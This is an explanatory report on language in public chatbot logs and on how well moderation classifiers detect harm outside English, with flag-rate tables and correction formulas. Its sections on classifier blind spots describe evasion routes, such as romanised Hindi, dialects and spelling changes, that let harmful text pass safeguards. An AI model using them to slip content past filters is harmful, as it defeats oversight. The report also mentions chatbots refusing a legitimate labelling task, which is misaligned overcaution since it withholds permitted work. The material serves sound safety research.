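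As an invented example, suppose users send 2,000 Hindi messages in Devanagari and 3,000 in Latin letters, and the language tagger labels half of the romanised messages as English and the other half as various smaller languages. The log then shows at most 2,000 Hindi messages, at least 60% fewer than the 5,000 it contains. The 1,500 messages tagged as English raise the English total from 780,000 to 781,500, a 0.2% change that is too small to notice. The other 1,500 could easily outnumber the genuine messages in several small languages. To find out how common romanised Hindi is, researchers have to search messages tagged as English and other Latin-script languages, because a search of those tagged as Hindi will miss it.

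### Mixed messages

Messages that mix languages are even harder to tag, because no single tag is right. Lingua has an experimental mode that splits a text into single-language stretches. It works best when each stretch has several long words, so a lone English noun in a Hindi sentence gives it very little evidence.

In *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats*, Churina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared taggers on messages of this kind. University students in Singapore donated 355,641 messages from private chats, mostly on WhatsApp and Telegram. Nearly all the students used English, often with Chinese, Malay or Tamil, and the median message was three words long. The researchers used Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 to tag each word, then compared its tags with those of fastText and of a language identifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model.

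Qwen2.5 agreed with fastText on 71% of tags and with the XLM-RoBERTa tool on 65%. That sounds respectable, but two taggers that answer "English" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.25 for fastText and 0.26 for the other tool. A kappa of 0.25 with 71% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement. Churina and colleagues suspect that the taggers agreed mainly on English and other common labels.

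In one example, "nihao i just had dinner", fastText tagged the romanised Chinese greeting as English, and the XLM-RoBERTa tool tagged it as Swahili. The same tools tagged "lemme", the casual spelling of "let me", as Slovenian and Italian. Qwen2.5 tagged both words correctly. Churina and colleagues conclude that it handles slang and romanised words better than the older tools, though it still makes mistakes among Asian languages.

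This small test covers only the 43 conversations in which the tools had split the text into the same number of words. The reference tags came from a model, not from people, so a low kappa shows that the taggers disagreed but not how often each was wrong. Most requests to a chatbot are longer than messages between friends, so they should get better tags. The amount of mixing in the corpus is also uncertain. Churina and colleagues give the share of mixed messages as 22% in one place and over 30% in another, but when they sort the chats into three groups by closeness, no group exceeds 20%.

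### Language in the donated histories

For the donated histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran langdetect on the first 5,000 characters the user wrote in each conversation and set aside conversations with fewer than 20 characters of user text. They report the results by user activity, such as requesting a task or expressing feelings and reflections.

| Country | Main language | Not in main language, task requests | Not in main language, expressive conversations |
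|---|---|---|---|
| India | English | 11.4% | 31.3% |
| Pakistan | English | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Nigeria | English | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 14.8% | 23.7% |

Requests for information fell between the two columns. By this measure, between 11% and 31% of the Indian conversations were not in English. The columns differ mostly because of subject matter. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the median gap was only 0.8 percentage points.

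Langdetect often misidentifies romanised text because it was trained on standard spelling. Some of these errors don't affect a label that records only whether a conversation was in the main language, here English. If langdetect labels romanised Hindi as Indonesian, the conversation still correctly counts as non-English. But if it labels the Hindi as English, the non-English share comes out too low.

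Short English messages can push the figure the other way if they are mislabelled as another language. Among the topics that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list, the largest gap was for casual greetings in Nigeria, where 51% of the expressive conversations were in English, against 90% of the others. Nigerians may well greet a chatbot in Yoruba, Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin, but some of the apparently non-English greetings may be English. A conversation needed only 20 characters to be included, which is shorter than "Hi, how are you today?", and langdetect recognised 59% of English word pairs in Lingua's tests. Without a hand-checked sample, we can't tell from the table whether the true shares are higher or lower.

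### What one tag per conversation hides

CLD2 can report that a text is, say, 80% English and 20% French, but LMSYS-Chat-1M gives each conversation a single language tag, which discards the 20%. A conversation with nine English messages and one in Zulu then looks the same as one entirely in English. The tag would therefore hide a user who switched to Zulu after a refusal in English, or a bilingual user who asked one personal question in Hindi during a long English conversation.

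Pasted material can also determine the language tag. Coding was the most common subject in the English conversations that Zheng and colleagues sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and program code is full of English keywords. A message with one Portuguese sentence above a hundred lines of Python could easily be tagged as English. The same could happen in the donated histories when a student pastes an English assignment and asks about it in romanised Urdu.

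Researchers often use these tags to choose which conversations to study. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used the language field that WildChat provides for each conversation to select English conversations about Python. Zeng and colleagues kept only English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M because their list of hostile expressions was in English. A sample chosen this way can still contain messages in other languages and romanised text mistagged as English. It also leaves out English messages from conversations with a different tag.

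Tagging each message separately would recover many of the language switches, but more of the tags would be wrong because each message contains less text than a whole conversation. Yan and colleagues tagged ShareChat's messages one by one and then combined the results for each conversation. The accuracy of the combined result depends on how they did this. A simple majority vote would give a one-word "ok" as much weight as a long paragraph, even though these tools are most likely to mistag messages like "ok".

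## How much flagged harmful traffic is not in English

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain language tags and moderation labels, so anyone with the full data could count the flagged messages in each language. No published count appears to cover the largest non-English languages. Researchers have published overall flag rates, each language's share of the data, and toxicity scores for 28 European languages. Depending on what one assumes about the missing figures, the non-English share of flagged user turns in WildChat could be from about 15% to more than 60%.

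### Flag rates in the two logs

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify over WildChat. The table gives the share of turns that each classifier flagged.

| | OpenAI | Detoxify | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 6.05% | 8.12% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot's reply | 5.18% | 3.91% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Both classifiers flagged only 36% of the user turns that at least one of them flagged. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. If nearly all the flags are correct, OpenAI's service found at most 58% of the toxic user turns (6.05 ÷ 10.46) and Detoxify at most 78%.

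Flags on user messages are a better measure of what people asked for than flags on replies, which depend partly on the model. In April and May 2023 the replies had a higher toxicity rate than the user messages, but this reversed after OpenAI updated its models in late June.

OpenAI's service flagged about 160,000 user turns in a log of 2.64 million turns, and 88.51% of the flagged turns had the sexual label. Only about 18,000 flagged turns, or 0.7% of all user turns, lacked it. The non-English share of flagged turns therefore mostly reflects how much of the sexual writing is not in English. Threats or harassment could have a very different mix of languages without changing that share much.

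Sexual content is less dominant in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues report that 62% of flagged conversations had the sexual label, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one conversation can have several labels.

Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's service on 1,000 random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 3.08% of the user turns, about half of WildChat's rate. If the examples were whole conversations, the sample had about 2,000 user turns, and the service flagged about 62 of them. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2.3% to 3.8%, so WildChat's rate is clearly higher. But the sample is much too small to compare languages. Russian, with 2.77% of turns, would contribute about 56 user turns, and at the overall rate the service would flag one or two of them.

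Rates per turn and per conversation can rank datasets in opposite orders. In ShareChat, OpenAI's service flagged 2.9% of user turns, slightly less than in the LMSYS sample. But Yan and colleagues found at least one flagged message, from the user or the chatbot, in 9.4% of ShareChat conversations, compared with 5.4% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Length probably explains much of the difference, since ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations average 2.02.

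Average conversation length also differs by language. In Creo's filtered data from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the average conversation had 2.14 messages in Lithuanian and 5.78 in Croatian. If a classifier flagged 3% of messages in both languages, independently of each other, it would flag about 6% of the Lithuanian conversations and 16% of the Croatian ones. A fair comparison between languages therefore has to measure flags per turn or adjust for conversation length.

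The choice of classifier also changes the mix of harms counted. *sharetrawl* used a cheap language model to screen whole conversations and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, to score those that looked suspicious. It flagged 6.15% of conversations. Of these, 84% had the label misinformation and only 13% the label sexual, almost the reverse of WildChat. The language with the most flags under one classifier may have few under the other.

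### Toxic conversations removed from the public WildChat

The standard public versions of WildChat leave out flagged conversations, which are the ones that matter most here. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes what these versions contain. The public version of the one-million release has 837,989 conversations after the removal of those that either classifier had flagged, 19% fewer than the 1,039,785 that Zhao and colleagues report for the full set. The public version of WildChat-4.8M has 3.20 million conversations, after the maintainers removed 1.54 million toxic ones, or 32% of the total.

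Repetition may explain part of the rise from 19% to 32%. Suh and colleagues dropped English conversations whose first message contained a run of seven words found more than 100 times in the data. This removed 36% of the English conversations in the older release but 76% of those that were new in the larger one. Both figures cover only non-toxic conversations. Toxic ones may be just as repetitive, since one circulating jailbreak prompt for erotica appears 3,903 times in the older release but came from only 211 users. If so, a few heavy users or automated scripts in one language could noticeably change that language's share of the flags.

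After removing duplicates, Suh and colleagues counted 474,405 English conversations among 826,319 in the older public version, or 57%. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* has almost the same number of English transcripts (478,498), which probably also came from the public version. If so, dividing 478,498 by the full total of 1,039,785 conversations gives an English share (46%) that is too low, because the total includes toxic conversations and the English count does not.

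Subtraction could then give the languages of the removed conversations. The full set has about 201,800 more conversations than the public version. If we knew how many of its conversations were in English, we could subtract the 478,498 that remained and get the number of English conversations removed:

English share of removed conversations = (1,039,785 × p − 478,498) ÷ 201,796

Here p is the English share of conversations in the full set, which does not seem to be published. If p equals the English share of turns, 53%, then about 64% of the removed conversations are not in English. If p is 58%, that share falls to 38%. Each percentage point in p changes the result by about five points, so small differences in conversation length between languages can change the estimate greatly.

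The removed conversations are also an imperfect measure of harmful requests, because the classifiers could flag a conversation for the chatbot's reply and Detoxify may make more mistakes in languages it does not support. Still, the calculation shows that most of WildChat's toxic conversations could be in languages other than English.

### Creo's comparison of 28 European languages

Creo published the most detailed comparison of toxicity by language in these logs, covering 2,951,678 messages. Creo's copy of WildChat had 990,372 conversations, more than the cleaned public version contains, so it must have included toxic ones.

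Both logs include scores from OpenAI's service, which rates each message between 0 and 1 in each of 11 categories. Creo took the highest of the 11 scores for each message and averaged these over all user messages in each language, rather than counting flags. A second measure used the mean of the 11 scores instead of the highest.

| Language | Average maximum score, user messages | Relative to English |
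|---|---|---|
| English, Dutch, Swedish, Catalan | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| French, German | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Spanish, Italian, Polish | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Portuguese | 0.017 | 0.3 |
| Ukrainian | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Greek | 0.0046 | 0.1 |

The ratios are rough because Creo gives the English score to only one significant figure.

An average score can differ from a flag rate. A language averages 0.05 if 5% of its messages score 1 and the rest score 0, but also if every message scores 0.05, in which case the service would probably flag none of them. English seems closer to the first pattern, since its scores have a standard deviation of 0.18 and that pattern would give 0.22. A small share of messages with very high scores therefore probably accounts for most of the English average, and the ratios in the table may be reasonable estimates of relative flag rates.

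Creo used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all messages by score, to check whether some languages ranked higher than they would by chance. Creo first rounded the scores to two decimal places so that tiny differences between harmless messages would count as ties. The languages differed significantly in every category except instructions for self-harm. The test statistic, H, was 8,424 for hate and 718 for sexual content, so the differences in rank were clearest for hate, which accounts for few of the flags.

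With this many messages, even a slight difference is statistically significant. Dividing H by the number of messages minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that language explains. For the maximum score, H was 3,511. If half of the messages came from users, the result is

3,511 ÷ 1,475,838 ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.2%. This is compatible with a tenfold difference between the English and Greek averages. Most messages in any language score close to zero, so knowing the language says little about any one message, while a few high scores determine the averages.

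Creo then compared the languages in pairs with Dunn's test, using the mean of the 11 categories and correcting for the large number of comparisons. English differed significantly from Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian, but not from Dutch, French or German. English also didn't differ significantly from Lithuanian, even though Lithuanian's average maximum score was less than a hundredth of English's, presumably because there were so few Lithuanian messages. For the languages with the fewest messages, the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that toxicity is equally common.

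Creo suggests that the differences may come from culture, language structure or biased toxicity scores. Bias in the scores is hard to rule out, since OpenAI's service may detect a smaller share of harmful text in Greek than in English. Pooling the two logs could also distort the comparison, because WildChat's flag rate is about twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language with most of its messages in WildChat could get a higher score even if its speakers behaved like everyone else on each site.

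### The missing figures for Chinese and Russian

Creo's 28 languages do not include Chinese or Russian, the two most common non-English languages in WildChat. Together they make up 25% of all turns and 53% of non-English turns. French, Spanish and German, which Creo covers, together make up 7% of all turns. The omission matters less for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Chinese and Russian make up about a quarter of non-English turns. The most common language there after English is Portuguese, which Creo includes.

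There appears to be no published count of flagged Chinese or Russian messages in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. report languages and flags separately. The *sharetrawl* page breaks down flags by platform and category but not by language, although the dataset has a language column. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label about 430,000 natural samples from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for a guard model that covers 17 languages, including Chinese and Russian. It charts the harm categories for all these samples together, and sexual ones are the most common.

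Creo's low Ukrainian score is not a reliable estimate for Russian, even though the languages are related. The score depends on who wrote to these chatbots in Ukrainian and how well the classifier handled their messages, and both may differ for Russian.

People may also have used WildChat's chatbot for different reasons depending on their language. Someone in China or Russia may have needed it to get ChatGPT's help with homework or office work, whereas an English speaker in the United States could use ChatGPT directly and may more often have come for the anonymity. If so, English would have a higher flag rate in WildChat than in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and Chinese and Russian would look safer by comparison. This is a guess, and the subtraction from the two versions of WildChat gives weak evidence of the opposite result.

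### The non-English share under different flag rates

Without these counts, the best available approach is to work out what each possible flag rate would imply. Let n be the non-English share of all turns and r the non-English flag rate divided by the English one. The non-English share of flagged turns is then

n × r ÷ (n × r + 1 − n)

In WildChat, the non-English share n is 0.47. If other languages have half the English flag rate, r is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.235 ÷ (0.235 + 0.53), so about 31% of flagged traffic is not in English. The table shows the results for both logs. Its last column converts WildChat's percentage into a number of turns, based on the 160,000 user turns that OpenAI's service flagged.

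| Non-English flag rate relative to English | Non-English share of flags, WildChat | Non-English share of flags, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Flagged non-English user turns, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 64% | 36% | 102,000 |
| Equal | 47% | 22% | 75,000 |
| Half | 31% | 12% | 49,000 |
| One fifth | 15% | 5% | 24,000 |

Creo's scores suggest that French and German turns are flagged at about 0.8 times the English rate, Spanish turns at 0.4 times and Greek turns at 0.1 times. These scores can't narrow the estimate of the total non-English share much, because so many of the turns are in Chinese and Russian. If we assume that turns in all other non-English languages together are flagged at half the English rate, the total depends on the rate for Chinese and Russian. If that rate is about 0.12 times the English rate, as Creo found for Ukrainian, then 21% of WildChat's flagged turns are not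 in English. The figure is 40% if the rate is the same as for English, and 54% if it is twice as high.

Even the lowest estimate in the table is about 24,000 flagged user turns in other languages. That is more than eight times the 2,835 translated prompts in MultiJail, although the real messages surely include many repeats and mostly concern sex. This should be enough real material to test safety systems in Chinese and Russian. A language with 0.1% of the turns, or about 2,640, would have only about 160 flagged turns at WildChat's overall flag rate of 6.05%, and about 32 at a fifth of that rate. Removing repeats and turns with the wrong language tag would lower both numbers.

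These are shares of flagged messages, not of harmful requests. If the classifier has lower recall in languages other than English, their true share of harmful requests is higher than the table shows. Wrong language tags have a smaller effect on the non-English total, but they can still lower it, since a flagged message in romanised Hindi may be tagged as English.

### English in red-team sets and safety research

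Most safety tests are far more heavily English than WildChat's flagged traffic, whichever row of the table is right. Yong and colleagues cite an earlier review in which every public safety evaluation set included English and only two also covered a second language, Chinese. Kumar and colleagues say almost all the safety datasets they list are limited to English or Chinese, or to a narrow part of safety. Using real traffic does not guarantee more languages, since LMSYS removed non-English messages before building ToxicChat.

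Yong and colleagues also measured which languages safety researchers study. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for research on language technology. They read the papers, discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety, and recorded the languages studied in the rest.

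| Year | English only | Another language or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues stress that the gap between research on English and research on other languages is widening, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the English-only share of papers has stayed at roughly three quarters or a little more, so research on other languages has grown about as fast as research on English.

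About 22% of the papers over the five years covered a language other than English. This looks close to some estimates for flagged traffic, but a paper counts in full however little attention it gives each language. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues found that researchers mostly study non-English languages in large groups and seldom examine one in depth.

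In the survey by Yong and colleagues, English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, the second most studied language. English has four times as many turns as Chinese in WildChat and 32 times as many in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so Chinese is understudied relative to its use in the first log but not the second. The survey also undercounts work published outside the venues it covers, including at Chinese-language venues and general machine-learning conferences, although Yong and colleagues chose the venues they expected to be the most linguistically diverse.

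About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) don't name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages does. When the language is missing, readers can easily mistake a result for a finding about chatbots in general. Company reports have a similar gap. Yong and colleagues found published system reports for 24 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

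## Whether moderation labels miss harm in other languages

Most published tests find that moderation classifiers work less well in other languages than in English, although at least one commercial system works about as well in them. Nobody appears to have published recall by language for the real messages in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The tests are therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons of flag rates between languages, but they aren't enough to correct those comparisons accurately.

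### Missed harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues warn that the recall of OpenAI's moderation service "may be low", so they expect more than the flagged 5% of conversations in their log to be harmful. When they read sample conversations, they found many potentially harmful ones that the service had not flagged. In one, a user wrote a racist statement as two lines of program code. Another contained a story in which a teacher asks a class of boys for a volunteer to be hanged.

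Their hard moderation test uses 110 messages that an older version of the service had missed. It has about 20 for each of OpenAI's five categories, and 25 of the 110 are harmless. The newer version's F1 was 0.36, and some general chatbots did no better. Claude 2 scored 0.32 and Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero, partly because they refused to do the task. For example, Llama answered one message about suicide with a crisis line number instead of naming the category.

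This test provides no evidence of a language gap, because Zheng and colleagues don't report results by language and the missed messages they print are all in English. The service did miss some obviously harmful requests in English, such as one for a story involving rape.

LMSYS found that existing classifiers did poorly on ToxicChat, an English-only dataset of real chatbot traffic, and attributed this to the difference between such messages and social media posts. Kumar and colleagues later ran newer systems on ToxicChat's harmful messages. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 46% of them, Google's moderation service 69%, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, 16%. Moderation labels on English messages are therefore a poor standard for judging labels in other languages, because a classifier can miss half the harmful messages in a log even when they are all in English.

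### How the errors arise

A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples which words and patterns tend to go with harm. If nearly all the examples are in English, a threat in Bengali may get a low score because it has little in common with the threats in the training data. Most current classifiers are built on multilingual models, so some of what they learn from English examples carries over to other languages, but usually less to those with little training text.

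OpenAI acknowledges in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that its previous model "had limited support for non-English languages". The new model, omni-moderation, did 42% better on an internal test in 40 languages. Its score was 5.6 times as high as the old model's in Bengali and 6.4 times as high in Telugu. If the maximum score is 1, the old model scored at most about 0.18 in Bengali.

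Zheng et al. and Zhao et al. published the flag rates for their chat logs before OpenAI released omni-moderation in September 2024, so those rates come from older models. OpenAI lists nine languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, in which the new model scores higher than the old one did in English. Russian, the third most common language in WildChat, is not on the list.

A classifier can also flag harmless text. If the word for an ethnic group appears mostly in hateful training examples, the classifier may treat the word as a sign of hate. According to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, the model tended to label sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" as hateful. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples in which the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". In an earlier version of the model, this raised a hate-detection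 score from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on little everyday text in a language has fewer chances to learn that a word is usually harmless in that language.

### Commercial and open classifiers on translated tests

Kumar and colleagues compared eleven classifiers, three of them their own, on four test sets with English and non-English versions. On all four sets, every classifier had a lower F1 score on the non-English versions than on the English one. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the classifiers on two sets of safety prompts, MultiJail and XSafety, and on RTP-LX, a set of toxic text.

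| Classifier | XSafety, English | XSafety, other | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 58.02 | 22.48 | 82.59 | 66.94 | 87.52 | 74.10 |
| Google moderation | 50.44 | 41.84 | 83.14 | 80.85 | 90.44 | 83.21 |
| Perspective | 27.64 | 6.64 | 53.79 | 45.37 | 97.09 | 81.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.84 | 25.70 | 79.92 | 78.14 | 48.51 | 44.87 |
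| MD Judge | 69.00 | 17.22 | 91.21 | 38.47 | 85.28 | 38.60 |
| PolyGuard | 72.07 | 35.33 | 93.93 | 86.44 | 91.34 | 83.21 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the classifier. On MultiJail, Google's service lost about 2 points outside English, while MD Judge, an open guard model trained mostly on English data, lost 53. Perspective, which scores rude wording, predictably did best on English toxic text and worst on English safety prompts.

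F1 mixes recall with precision, but nearly all the prompts in MultiJail are harmful, so almost any flag is correct. If precision is 1, then

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

and omni-moderation's scores on MultiJail correspond to a recall of about 70% in English and 50% in the other languages. The same conversion would be unsafe for XSafety, where false flags may account for part of the low scores.

Kumar and colleagues had to label XSafety and MultiJail automatically, so the correct answers are uncertain. Both sets also use translated test questions, while most of the flagged messages in WildChat are sexual writing that users typed themselves. A classifier with 50% recall on MultiJail could therefore have higher or lower recall on the Chinese and Russian messages in WildChat.

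Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on separate collections of toxic text in several languages. Omni-moderation caught 54% and 87% of the toxic text in two English collections, 42% in a Ukrainian one, 34% in a set of Thai tweets and nearly 100% in a Portuguese collection. The collections differ in content as well as language, so most of these differences are hard to interpret. The result for DuoGuard, an open guard model, is clearer because its drop is too large for harder examples to explain. It caught more than 93% of the toxic text in both English collections and less than 1% in the Ukrainian one.

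### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test that measured both kinds of error against the accuracy of native speakers. They used sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. In each language, about 140 sentences express hate without slurs, swearing or open insults, and between 882 and 973 others look similar but are harmless, for example because they quote hate to object to it.

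The five systems were a list of offensive words, an open toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The table gives the percentage of implicit hate each system missed and the percentage of harmless sentences it flagged. The Hindi in the test suite is in Latin letters.

| System | Missed: English | Missed: Arabic | Missed: romanised Hindi | Wrongly flagged: English | Wrongly flagged: Arabic | Wrongly flagged: romanised Hindi |
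|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 61 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 4 | 0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 42 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 44 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15 | 50 | 72 | 41 | 43 | 23 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 9 | 63 | 77 | 26 | 29 | 20 |
| PolyGuard | 1 | 16 | 40 | 61 | 69 | 57 |

The three guard models missed between 40% and 77% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi. They also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so counting only false flags would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. The word list flagged nothing in romanised Hindi, hateful or harmless, because its Hindi words are in Devanagari.

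PolyGuard flagged a larger share of harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Lowering its threshold for Arabic would catch more hate but would also flag even more harmless sentences, and raising it would do the reverse.

Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so that the comparison between systems wouldn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. In English, PolyGuard scored 0.87 and native speakers scored 0.99. In romanised Hindi, PolyGuard scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, and native speakers scored 0.92.

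Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of native speakers. Three of the other four were in French, where the annotators were easy to match because they had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. A larger model helped only in some languages. Across nine languages, the large Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 and the small one 0.65, but both scored 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

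With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, the toxicity classifier missed more hate in French (54%, against 25% in Portuguese) and flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese (58%, against 42% in French). Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A log labelled by this classifier would make Portuguese speakers look more hateful than French speakers even if they wrote equivalent messages. Its low miss rate in romanised Hindi is less impressive because it also flagged most of the harmless Hindi sentences.

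These gaps are larger than chance would produce. PolyGuard's miss rate differed by 39 percentage points between its best and worst languages, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 if it worked equally well in all of them. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to chat logs, because each language has only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate, the guard models' developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, and subtle hate is harder to detect than most chatbot requests. The authors also work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells harm detection, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fail.

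### A dialect, an English variety and a counter-example

Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, tested three general systems on 630 social media comments in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. About half of the comments were toxic. Two of the systems, OpenAI's omni-moderation and Mistral's moderation service, each caught only about 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-toxic ones. Both failed to flag a comment that called someone neither a man nor a woman and asked God to curse whoever had raised him.

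Assoudi prompted Claude 3 Haiku to act as a moderator, and it caught 94% of the toxic comments. It also flagged about 65% of the harmless ones, a figure calculated from its other scores. Measuring toxicity by counting flags would therefore give a much higher figure with Claude than with OpenAI's service for the same comments.

The 47% is hard to interpret because Assoudi had no matching English test. It is almost the same as omni-moderation's recall on the English messages in ToxicChat, but far below its 87% on one collection of toxic English text. The audit also leaves out romanised Darija, because Assoudi removed comments written mostly in Latin letters and deleted the Latin letters from the rest. The best result, a recall of 81% with few false flags, came from a classifier made by Assoudi's own company, which also supplied some of the test labels.

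Unusual spelling can make moderation less accurate, even in a variety of English. *LionGuard 2*, a 2025 paper on moderation in Singapore, tested OpenAI's moderation service on Singlish, the local variety. The service's F1 score fell from 64.0 on the original messages to 52.2 after random changes to spelling, capitals and punctuation, while the locally trained classifier's score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. A classifier that depends on standard spelling could have similar problems with romanised text.

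Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found no loss of recall outside English. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial product, on 2,332 AI-written messages about harms such as fraud and bullying. The product caught 88.6% of the harmful messages in English, 92.6% in Ukrainian and 97.9% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Of 238 messages that existed in both English and Ukrainian, it classified four correctly only in English and seven correctly only in Ukrainian. It wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian (4.3%) than of those in English (1.3%), though the numbers were small.

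This result makes it harder to argue that classifiers must always do worse outside English. It is weaker evidence about ordinary messages, because AI-written tests may be too easy. Recall was 94% on messages written by Claude but 68% on a small English set from a model that Tuzhykov kept out of the main test. Another software company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the study.

### Evidence from chatbots in use

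Anthropic has looked for classifier errors in its own traffic. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that summarises conversations with Claude and groups similar ones, so that analysts can see patterns without reading the conversations. To check the company's safety classifiers, they had a Claude model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

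The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers may have missed harm in groups with high ratings but few flags. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules forbid, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

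The translation result doesn't by itself show that the classifiers miss harm in other languages, because it concerns a task that people ask Claude to do, and Tamkin and colleagues don't report recall by language. The classifiers may have struggled with the foreign text, or they may have treated translation as harmless. The method also takes a Claude model's ratings as the truth, so it can't find harm that both the model and the classifiers miss, which could well happen more often in low-resource languages.

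Outside researchers found a much larger difference in Microsoft's Copilot, though they tested election questions rather than harmful requests. According to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Copilot blocked 93% of prompts about EU elections in English and 23% in Greek. For US elections, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. German has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Microsoft may have set up the filter differently for each language or not checked it outside English.

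### Correcting a flag rate

The flag rate in a log depends on how much harm there is and on both kinds of classifier error:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Prevalence is the share of messages that are truly harmful. In the invented example below, it is 5% in all three columns.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
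| Truly harmful | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful and flagged | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless but flagged | 95 | 95 | 285 |
| Flag rate | 4.95% | 2.95% | 4.85% |

Language A seems to contain 40% less harm than English when harm is measured only by flags. In language B, false flags offset the missed harm, so its flag rate is almost the same as that of English. About 59% of language B's flags are wrong, compared with 19% in English. Similar flag rates in two languages therefore don't show that a classifier works equally well in both.

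If recall and the false positive rate are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For language A this gives (0.0295 − 0.01) ÷ (0.4 − 0.01) = 0.05, the correct 5%. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. Assuming 2% instead of 1% would give 2.5%, half the true figure.

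The rarer harmful messages are, the larger the share of flags that are false positives. Tuteliq Detect had a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% for English messages about social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up information or access). Half of Tuzhykov's test messages were harmful, so about 96% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would make about 18% of the flags correct.

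When there are few false flags, a simpler correction is enough. Dividing a language's flag rate relative to English by its recall relative to English gives an estimate of how common harm is relative to English. For example, if WildChat's classifier flagged non-English turns at half the English rate, 31% of its flags would be outside English. If its recall on non-English turns were also half as high, harm would be equally common in both groups, and 47% of harmful turns would be non-English.

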